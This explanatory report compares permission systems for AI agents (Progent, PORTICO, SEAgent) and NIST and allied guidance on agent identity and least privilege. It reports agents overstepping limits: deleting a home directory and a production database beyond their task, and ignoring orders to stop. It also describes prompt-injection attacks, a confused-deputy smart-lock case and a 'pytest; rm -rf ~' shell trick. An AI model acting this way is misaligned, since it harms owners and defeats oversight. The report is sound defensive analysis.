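A gateway usually applies the same rules whatever the agent is doing. If the piano tuner's gateway lets her agent send mail, the agent can send mail even when it is only sorting invoices. Some researchers have built systems that set an agent's permissions for each task, as ceLLMate does for websites, and change them as the work goes on. Their tests give some of the few available figures on how much work agents fail to finish when their permissions are narrow.

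### A rule in Progent

*Progent* (2025) describes a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules before the call runs. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the tool's arguments, the values the agent fills in, such as an email's recipient. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern.

Suppose the tuner asks her agent to send the quarter's total to her accountant. In simplified notation, one rule could be:

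```
allow send_email(to, body, attachments)
when to == ACCOUNTANT and attachments.length == 0
```

Here `ACCOUNTANT` stands for the accountant's address. If this were the only rule, Progent would treat three calls as follows:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email(ACCOUNTANT, "The total is 4,200", [])` | Allowed | Both conditions hold |
| `send_email(STRANGER, "The total is 4,200", [])` | Blocked | The recipient is wrong |
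| `delete_email(17)` | Blocked | No rule allows this tool |

Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then gives the agent the reason and tells it to continue the task another way, but it can instead end the run or ask the user. Ordinary code makes the decision, so the same call always gets the same answer under the same rules, a kind of consistency that critics of auto mode wanted.

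Unlike a sandbox, the rule can distinguish an email to the accountant from an email to a thief. But it doesn't check the body, so the agent could still paste a private letter into a message to the accountant. The researchers don't claim to stop attacks that use only permitted calls, so they left two travel attacks out of their tests. In both, the hostile text only steered the agent from one genuine hotel to another.

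### Changing the rules during a task

People can write Progent rules that apply to every task, but writing rules by hand for each new request would be impractical, so a language model writes those. At the start, this model is given only the user's request and the list of tools. The tuner's request doesn't contain her accountant's address, so the first set of rules might let the agent read her contacts and send mail to anyone. Once the agent has looked up the address, the model can propose restricting mail to that address.

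After each tool call, the model first decides whether the rules might need changing, without seeing what the call returned. If it decides that they might, it then reads the result and proposes new rules. A solver, which is a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the proposal with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, the new rules P′ are a narrowing when

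A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change is a narrowing if the new rules allow no call that the old ones block. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval. Giving the tuner's agent permission to read her mail so it can look for a missing invoice would be an expansion.

Owners can set Progent to approve every expansion of the agent's permissions, deny every expansion, approve them only for certain tools, or send them to a person. Between approvals, the permissions can only shrink. This guarantee holds even if hostile text has manipulated the model that proposes the rules, because the solver doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

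### Permissions that outlast their step

Progent narrows its rules only when the model proposes it, so a permission needed for one step may last until the task ends. Permissions in AC4A and Wirken can also outlast the step that needed them. If the agent later reads hostile text or makes a mistake, it can still use the old permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws permissions when a step ends.

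PORTICO works from a contract, a file that somebody prepares before the task. The contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what is always forbidden. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a time limit to `src/api.py` and then make a matching change in `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test, and proceeds as follows:

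1. The agent requests access to the serialization file. The request doesn't open the file.
2. PORTICO finds a matching entry in the contract and issues two capability tokens. One permits reading and writing the serialization file, and the other permits reading its test.
3. The agent uses the tokens from its next turn onwards.
4. When the chosen tests pass, PORTICO cancels both tokens and removes them from the options it shows the model.

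Each token covers one resource and only the effects stated for it, so the token for reading the serialization test doesn't permit changing that test. The event that ends a grant must come from a source PORTICO trusts, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, the program that manages the workflow, or a person. The model can't end a grant by writing that it has finished the step. The agent also needs a new trusted event to get the permission back.

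The table lists what the agent may use after each step. "API files" means `src/api.py` and its test, and "serialization files" means the other file and its test.

| Step | With revocation | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | API files | API files |
| The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`, which the contract forbids | API files | API files |
| The agent requests the serialization file | API files and serialization files | API files and serialization files |
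| The agent edits the serialization file | API files and serialization files | API files and serialization files |
| The tests pass | API files | API files and serialization files |
| The agent tries to edit the serialization file again | API files, so PORTICO refuses | API files and serialization files, so the edit goes through |

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO against a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file after its grant had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. Rereading is fairly harmless, because the model may still have the file's contents in its conversation, which PORTICO can't erase, but changing files does more damage. In six cases with a live model, covering file changes, `git` changes and network requests, PORTICO blocked every action attempted after its grant had ended,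 and the other version allowed them all.

In those six cases, a planted instruction told the agent to reuse its old permission. The results therefore confirm that revocation works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, no agent took a forbidden action, even with full access.

PORTICO also hides unavailable options from the model, on the theory that a model that can see them will waste effort planning around them. The evidence is mixed. In one set of tests, agents made 67 blocked attempts with the options hidden and 84 with them visible. In another, they made 48 with the options hidden and 39 with them visible.

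### Tracking where information came from

Neither Progent's rules nor PORTICO's tokens take account of where the agent got a value. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk with an attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID number in a recent message. An attacker adds text with a different ID to the message. The agent makes exactly the planned calls, in order, but gives the attacker access.

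Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program whatever the program requests. SELinux, a security layer for Linux, works this way. In SEAgent, every tool has labels, which include how much harm it can do and whether its output may contain text that nobody has checked. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. Its rules then forbid certain paths through the graph. In words, one of the sample rules is:

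*Deny any path from an external tool with unchecked output to a tool that changes or carries out something of moderate or high sensitivity.*

If the message tool counts as external and unchecked, this rule would keep the attacker out of the house. It would also keep the daughter out, because SEAgent records that the agent read the message before granting access but can't determine whether the ID is right. The rule would probably also stop the tuner's agent from emailing her accountant once it had searched her mailbox for the missing invoice.

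Tracking also helps when one agent misleads another. In a case study, a search agent from an outside supplier secretly asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door whenever the user searches the web. The lock agent is a confused deputy, because it has permission to open the door and the search agent doesn't. SEAgent follows the path from the untrusted agent to the lock and blocks the call.

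An agent can't relax SEAgent's rules, but its user can. Some rules can trigger a prompt to the user instead of a refusal, and the user can then permanently allow the same pattern. Users can also edit the rules. The rules are therefore "mandatory" for the agent more than for the user, unless a company prevents its staff from changing them.

SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, while Progent blocks such actions. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input leads them to, but that wasn't true of the agent that deleted Guillemot's home directory. Under the sample rules, SEAgent would probably have allowed that deletion, because the agent doesn't seem to have acted on text from an untrusted source.

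### What the tests measured

AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB) contain simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the text an agent reads. API-Bank measures tool use without attacks. Santos-Grueiro wrote his own coding tasks, some with tempting forbidden files nearby and some that needed files outside the starting permissions. The table compares each system with an agent that had no such limits.

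| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that worked, or runs with forbidden actions | Work completed | Delay and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% fell to 1.0% | About the same, shown only in a chart | No time given; 6% of rule changes needed approval |
| Progent on ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% fell to 3.9% | About the same, shown only in a chart | No time given |
| PORTICO, forbidden files nearby | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% fell to 0% | Not the purpose of the test | No time given |
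| PORTICO, extra files needed | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 8% out of scope fell to 0% | 97% of tasks fell to 87% | One extra turn for each grant |
| PORTICO, hostile text nearby | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 31% fell to 0% | 100% of tasks in both | One extra turn for each grant |
| SEAgent on AgentDojo | Not named in the main text | 39.1% fell to 0% | Not given | Not given |
| SEAgent on API-Bank, one request per task | Not named in the main text | No attacks | Correct calls: 70% rose to 75% with one tool, 79% fell to 71% with two, 63% rose to 68% with three or more | 10.8 seconds fell to 9.0 with one tool, 10.4 rose to 11.2 with two, 15.5 fell to 12.8 with three or more |
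| SEAgent on API-Bank, full conversations | Not named in the main text | No attacks | Correct calls: 73% fell to 68% | 1.8 seconds rose to 5.8 with one tool |

The gap between Progent's 1.0 per cent and SEAgent's zero on AgentDojo doesn't show that SEAgent is safer, because the two results aren't comparable. Progent left out the two hotel attacks, and the two papers used different agent setups. Progent's figure also comes from a deliberately careless setting in which the system approved every expansion. It fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the rules.

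Progent's reduction of about 39 percentage points is also partly due to the age of the model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8 per cent of attacks worked without Progent, and 0.5 per cent with it. Progent still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but this lowered the success rate by only about six points.

PORTICO's zeros differ from the others because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scorer counted as forbidden. They show that PORTICO enforced its contracts but don't test whether those contracts were right. The completion figures also measure different things, since API-Bank scores individual tool calls and PORTICO's tests score whole tasks.

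SEAgent's results on stopping attacks and on completing tasks come from different benchmarks. This matters because AgentDojo includes tasks such as managing email, where an agent often has to read a stranger's message and then act. A system could stop every attack there by refusing all such tasks. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent used Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would let through instructions that a stranger planted there.

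Ji and colleagues describe the effect on API-Bank as small, but with full conversations the share of correct calls fell from 74 to 50 per cent in two-tool tasks and rose from 67 to 78 per cent in tasks with three or more tools. Blocking calls can hardly make an agent better at choosing them, so much of this variation is probably chance or an effect of SEAgent's separate memory system. On another benchmark, which uses several agents, SEAgent completed slightly more travel tasks and clearly more mortgage tasks than the ordinary set-up. But the researchers left the access rules out of that test, so it didn't measure how the rules affect task completion.

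### What narrow permissions cost

PORTICO's tests show most clearly how much work narrow permissions can prevent. Santos-Grueiro found that agents limited to their starting permissions finished 21 per cent of the tasks that needed extra files, compared with 87 per cent when they could request temporary grants and 97 per cent with full access. Some of the extra work done under full access was less valuable than it appears, because the agent went outside its task in 8 per cent of those runs.

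Withdrawing permissions can keep agents from finishing their work. In the main test of 14 tasks on real projects, agents finished every task with or without revocation. In a further set that used several models, they finished 31 of 42 with revocation and all 42 without it. Santos-Grueiro attributes the failures to contracts that ended a grant too early or gave no way to renew it, and to models that didn't request permission again.

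He also classified 80 unfinished runs from the main experiments by cause:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| PORTICO blocked harmless work near hostile text | 30 |
| The grant was too narrow | 20 |
| The agent had no way to request what it needed | 15 |
| The model performed inconsistently | 15 |

A better contract could fix many of these failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 finished all three tasks they tried under PORTICO. Gemini 3.5 Flash finished only one of three, though it finished all three with full access. Three tasks are too few to show whether PORTICO's restrictions hinder stronger models less, but Gemini did no better when its permissions weren't revoked, so revocation didn't cause its failures.

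### Who writes the rules

PORTICO's contract must list in advance every file the agent may request. If the contract's writer doesn't foresee that the serialization file will matter, the agent can't get access to it. This suits a project with familiar boundaries better than an open-ended job. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered his 70 test tasks, so people wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch, but he didn't measure how long writing or checking them takes.

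SEAgent needs fewer rules because one rule about unchecked text can cover any number of tools. But someone must label the tools, and the Wikipedia case shows how much can depend on one label. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

Progent reduces the work by having a model write the rules, but that model may read hostile text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted instructions could make the model loosen the rules. That criticism concerns an earlier design. In the current one, the solver detects any expansion of the permissions, so hostile text can't widen them without approval. The researchers also tested three kinds of attack on the rule-writing model with every expansion approved, and the attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before.

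An attacker may not need broader permissions, though. Suppose the tuner's first rules let the agent email anyone, and a planted message claims that her accountant has a new address. The model could propose restricting mail to that address. Because this narrows the agent's permissions, Progent would apply it without asking her, and the agent could then send the total only to the attacker. The first rules already allowed the agent to email the attacker, but the tuner might wrongly believe that the narrower rule protects her. Writing the rule herself, with the right address, would prevent this.

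Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than Progent's best result suggests. The researchers got attacks down to zero by assuming a user who would never approve an unrestricted payment tool or a malicious address. Anthropic's study of approval prompts suggests that few users are that careful. But Progent asks for approval much less often, which should help people pay attention. The result with automatic approval also suggests that even a careless user would keep most of the protection.

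### Whether rules can describe a shell command

Rules about arguments work well for an email tool, because its arguments describe most of what it does. But a shell tool's main argument is a command, which may start a program that does almost anything. A rule that allows any command beginning with `pytest`, a common program for running tests, would also allow `pytest; rm -rf ~`, which runs the tests and then deletes the home directory. A stricter pattern could block the added `rm` command, but whoever writes the rule would have to think of every such trick.

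PORTICO works out which files, websites and kinds of effect a command involves, rather than only matching its text, and checks each against the agent's permissions. If it can't classify a command, it refuses it or sends it for approval. It always refuses a few dangerous commands, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. This is safer than a list of patterns, but agents lose some of the flexibility that makes a shell useful.

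PORTICO still can't control what a permitted program does once it starts. In PORTICO's example, the agent may edit `tests/test_api.py` and run it, so it could write a test that reads the forbidden packaging notes or deletes a folder, and the command to run that test would look the same. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in auto mode when a project's own files determined what a command did. PORTICO relies on a separate sandbox for this reason. In the timeout task, a sandbox could hide the packaging notes from every program the agent starts, while PORTICO decided when the agent could edit the serialization file directly. To limit what a test program could write at each step, the sandbox would have to change its own limits as grants begin and end.

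Progent can also miss shell commands. Owners can add it to a finished agent by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, but the proxy can't check built-in tools that bypass it. Coding agents such as Codex have a built-in shell, so a developer would have to add Progent to the agent's own code to check the shell's commands. Progent also doesn't support rules for clicks on a screen.

### Short tests and long jobs

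No test of these permission systems lasted nearly as long as some of the jobs agents have done in practice. PORTICO's agents had between 4 and 10 steps for each task, while Sumner's translation of Bun took 11 days and the engineer at Nuro left an agent running for seven hours.

Narrow permissions could lower completion rates more as jobs get longer. Suppose a long job consists of ten pieces, each as hard as PORTICO's tasks that needed extra files, and a failure in any piece stops the whole job. If the pieces succeed or fail independently, an agent with full access would finish about 74 per cent of such jobs (0.97 to the tenth power), and an agent under PORTICO would finish about 25 per cent. The PORTICO figure is probably too pessimistic, because a person could widen a grant and let the agent continue. But the owner would then have to be available, which is a problem for someone who wants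 to leave an agent working overnight.

Only 6 per cent of Progent's rule changes needed approval, but a job with 1,000 rule changes would produce about 60 requests, which could be enough to cause approval fatigue. An owner could avoid reviewing them by automatically denying every request for more permissions, but the agent would then have to finish the job with the permissions it had left.

An agent that works for hours will also collect more permissions it no longer needs and read more text that might contain instructions to use them. PORTICO could therefore help more in long jobs than it did in the tests, but it could also withdraw permissions too early more often. Measuring both effects would require running the same long jobs with and without revocation, and counting human interventions as well as finished tasks.

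## What NIST and national cyber agencies ask for

Like Progent and PORTICO, official advice on agents recommends narrow permissions that expire when the task ends. But NIST, the US standards agency, starts with identity. A service can't apply the right limits to a request unless it can tell that an agent sent it, which agent, and whom the agent is working for.

### Ten tenets for agent identity

According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people commonly share their own passwords and tokens with agents. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the person, and nobody can later prove which of them made a payment. This matters most in areas such as finance and health, where people must not be able to deny what they did. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever runs it.

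On 27 October, Booth and colleagues (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets for the systems that manage agents' identities and permissions. The summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* covers five kinds of requirement:

- Each agent has an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an investigator can trace it back to whoever launched it.
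- The agent's access is minimal and temporary, and someone can revoke it early.
- What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try, so a model that wants to delete a file can't also give itself permission.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- A log records the agent's actions in a way that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

NIST expects organisations to combine these protections. Suppose an agent helps a support clerk answer messages, and a customer's message tells it to delete another customer's account. If the agent obeys, it becomes a confused deputy. Recording that the agent acts for the clerk lets the system also apply the clerk's rights, as in permission intersection. Least privilege can remove the agent's right to delete accounts altogether. Keeping the rules away from the model prevents the message from changing them. Deterministic decisions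 always give the same answer to the same request, so the agent can't get through by trying again.

Progent's rules come close to meeting the last of these requirements, but Claude Code's auto mode wouldn't meet it by itself.

The tenets are non-binding advice from a blog post. They grew out of *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, that drew more than 600 responses. One of its questions was how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, which is also the main difficulty with open-ended tasks.

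NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every tenet. According to Biometric Update, the centre will use the tenets to guide demonstrations for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide with working examples. Until those demonstrations produce results, the tenets are supported mainly by experience with older identity systems, not by measurements of how safely and productively agents work under them.

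### A coding agent with a developer's token

The NCCoE announced in *Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations (DevSecOps) Practices* that software development will come first. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow web page and put the new version on her company's staging system. She runs the agent in her own terminal, and her cloud token is in a settings file. The token never expires and permits everything she is allowed to do, including changing production. This set-up falls short on all five kinds of requirement.

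| Requirement | What is wrong now | What would change | What she would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | The cloud's log shows her name for everything | The agent gets its own account on the laptop and its own cloud identity, linked to her | Time for setting them up, and the convenience of her existing logins |
| Minimal, temporary access | The token covers production and never expires | The agent gets a token for staging that lasts a few hours | Work stops if the agent needs something else or the token expires overnight |
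| Separate decisions | Only a written instruction tells the agent to leave production alone | The cloud service or an access gateway refuses requests to change production | Someone has to write the rules, and some harmless requests will fail |
| People for high stakes | The agent can release software to customers without asking | She or a colleague approves each release | The agent can't finish a release while everyone is asleep |
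| Protected records | The agent can edit the session logs in her home folder | Another machine keeps a copy that the agent can't change | Some privacy, because the logs also show how she works |

The cloud provider's own log is probably already out of the agent's reach, but it is of limited use when the agent and an employee share a token. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log can show that an employee's account opened a system without showing whether the employee did it, the agent did it on request, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

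The narrower token would probably hinder her agent the most, since PORTICO's agents finished fewer tasks when they had to request extra files. It should hinder the agent less on a job she repeats every week. This option also requires her cloud provider to offer a suitable token.

Giving the agent a new identity won't help if it can still read the old token. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The developer would have to revoke the old token or move it somewhere the agent can't read it.

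NIST also recommends ways to make a stolen token useless. One, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the sender to prove with each request that it holds a matching secret key, much like the second key in Silverlock's design. This wouldn't restrain a manipulated agent that can use both the token and the key. Official guidance on tokens is further along than the tenets. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the final token guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers in September, after receiving nearly 250 comments on the draft.

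These cloud measures don't protect the files on her laptop. NIST accepts that developers will keep running agents locally, and suggests using a hardened harness or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

### Low-risk tasks and narrow access

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States give stricter advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is dated 21 July. The agencies tell governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

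The agencies consider agents suitable for repetitive, well-defined work. They add that an organisation should ask whether it could drop a low-value task, which may be safer than automating it. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the guidance allows organisations to give agents more autonomy gradually, as their controls mature.

By favouring routine work, the agencies avoid the hardest part of the problem, but they also rule out much of what makes agents attractive. Yue's inbox would probably be too sensitive, as would the piano tuner's invoices and mail. The Bun translation was hardly repetitive, but it might qualify if the agents ran on a machine with nothing else of value.

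Choosing a low-risk task isn't enough. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job in staging, and the danger came from a token that also worked in production. The agencies' advice on access would have helped more than their advice on choosing tasks.

Privilege is one of five groups of risks in the guidance, along with design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. These risks can make one another worse when agents delegate work. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from Permit, describes one agent calling a second, which then calls a service. The service often receives only the second agent's credential, so it can't check what the user originally allowed. Permit sells access controls, but the problem affects any system that doesn't pass the user's limits along with the request.

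On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include least privilege, machines that are discarded after one use, and network access only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

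The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. A theft caused by prompt injection would not, because the agencies count an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. The owner may suffer the same loss either way, so a company that deploys agents needs plans for both.

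In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, harness, host and network but leave out identities and API tokens. A deployed agent uses these to act on other companies' systems. The October tenets fill part of that gap, but they are also voluntary.

### Whether a person must always be involved

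US officials disagree about how closely people should supervise agents. MeriTalk reports that Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection told a conference in Washington on 21 October that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. He also said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges.

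The two may differ less in practice than in words. A person can be in the loop by approving every action, or by setting the task and checking the result, and MeriTalk doesn't report which Phogat meant. If he meant every action, the evidence is against him, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. NIST gives a similar warning, comparing an agent that keeps asking for permission to an attacker who sends login notifications until the victim taps "allow".

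Rojas's alternative depends more on restricted privileges than on monitoring. At PocketOS, an alert to staff would have come too late to prevent the deletion. Monitoring works better when software can immediately block a request or withdraw a permission. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, which sells such controls, told the same conference that employees also need a "kill switch". Yue's experience suggests that the switch should work without the agent's cooperation, since her typed orders to stop had no effect.

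NIST's approach of involving people when the stakes rise would take less staff time than having them approve every action, but the system must recognise which actions are serious. NIST also mentions reducing the number of prompts with approved "flight plans", where a user would review the agent's plan once, before it starts. This suits predictable work better than open-ended tasks, where the plan may have to change halfway through.

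Letting an agent ask its user for help also creates a risk, because the agent can ask for a password. A user who provides one has given the agent the kind of shared credential that NIST wants to eliminate. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should not request sensitive information this way.

### One person with one laptop

Identity rules suit an organisation better than a person working alone. A company may already have a directory of accounts, administrators who issue credentials and auditors who read logs. The piano tuner would have to do all of this work herself. She also has less use for the logs, because she knows that any action in her mailbox came from her, her agent or an intruder.

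She could still follow parts of the advice, for example by giving the agent a separate account on her laptop and a read-only mail login, if her provider offers one. But she would then have to email the total to her accountant herself.

NIST agrees that consumer use is harder, mainly because a bank or shop has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at ways to give agents their own logins, tied to the user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

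Some specialists doubt that identity systems designed for people can simply be extended to agents. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, tried to add agents to its existing risk framework and decided agents needed a separate one. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, agents may exist for only a few seconds, and anyone running one can copy it many times. An agent may also gain new abilities while its permissions stay the same, so an earlier decision to trust it may no longer be justified.

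A reader commenting on NIST's August post raises a different objection: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." For example, a verified identity and a short-lived token wouldn't stop the tuner's agent from sending her accountant a private letter.

NIST says the "secure path" for consumers must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing their credentials. For the tuner, that would mean a mail provider offering a login for her agent that can read invoices and write only to her accountant, and that takes no more effort to set up than handing over her password.
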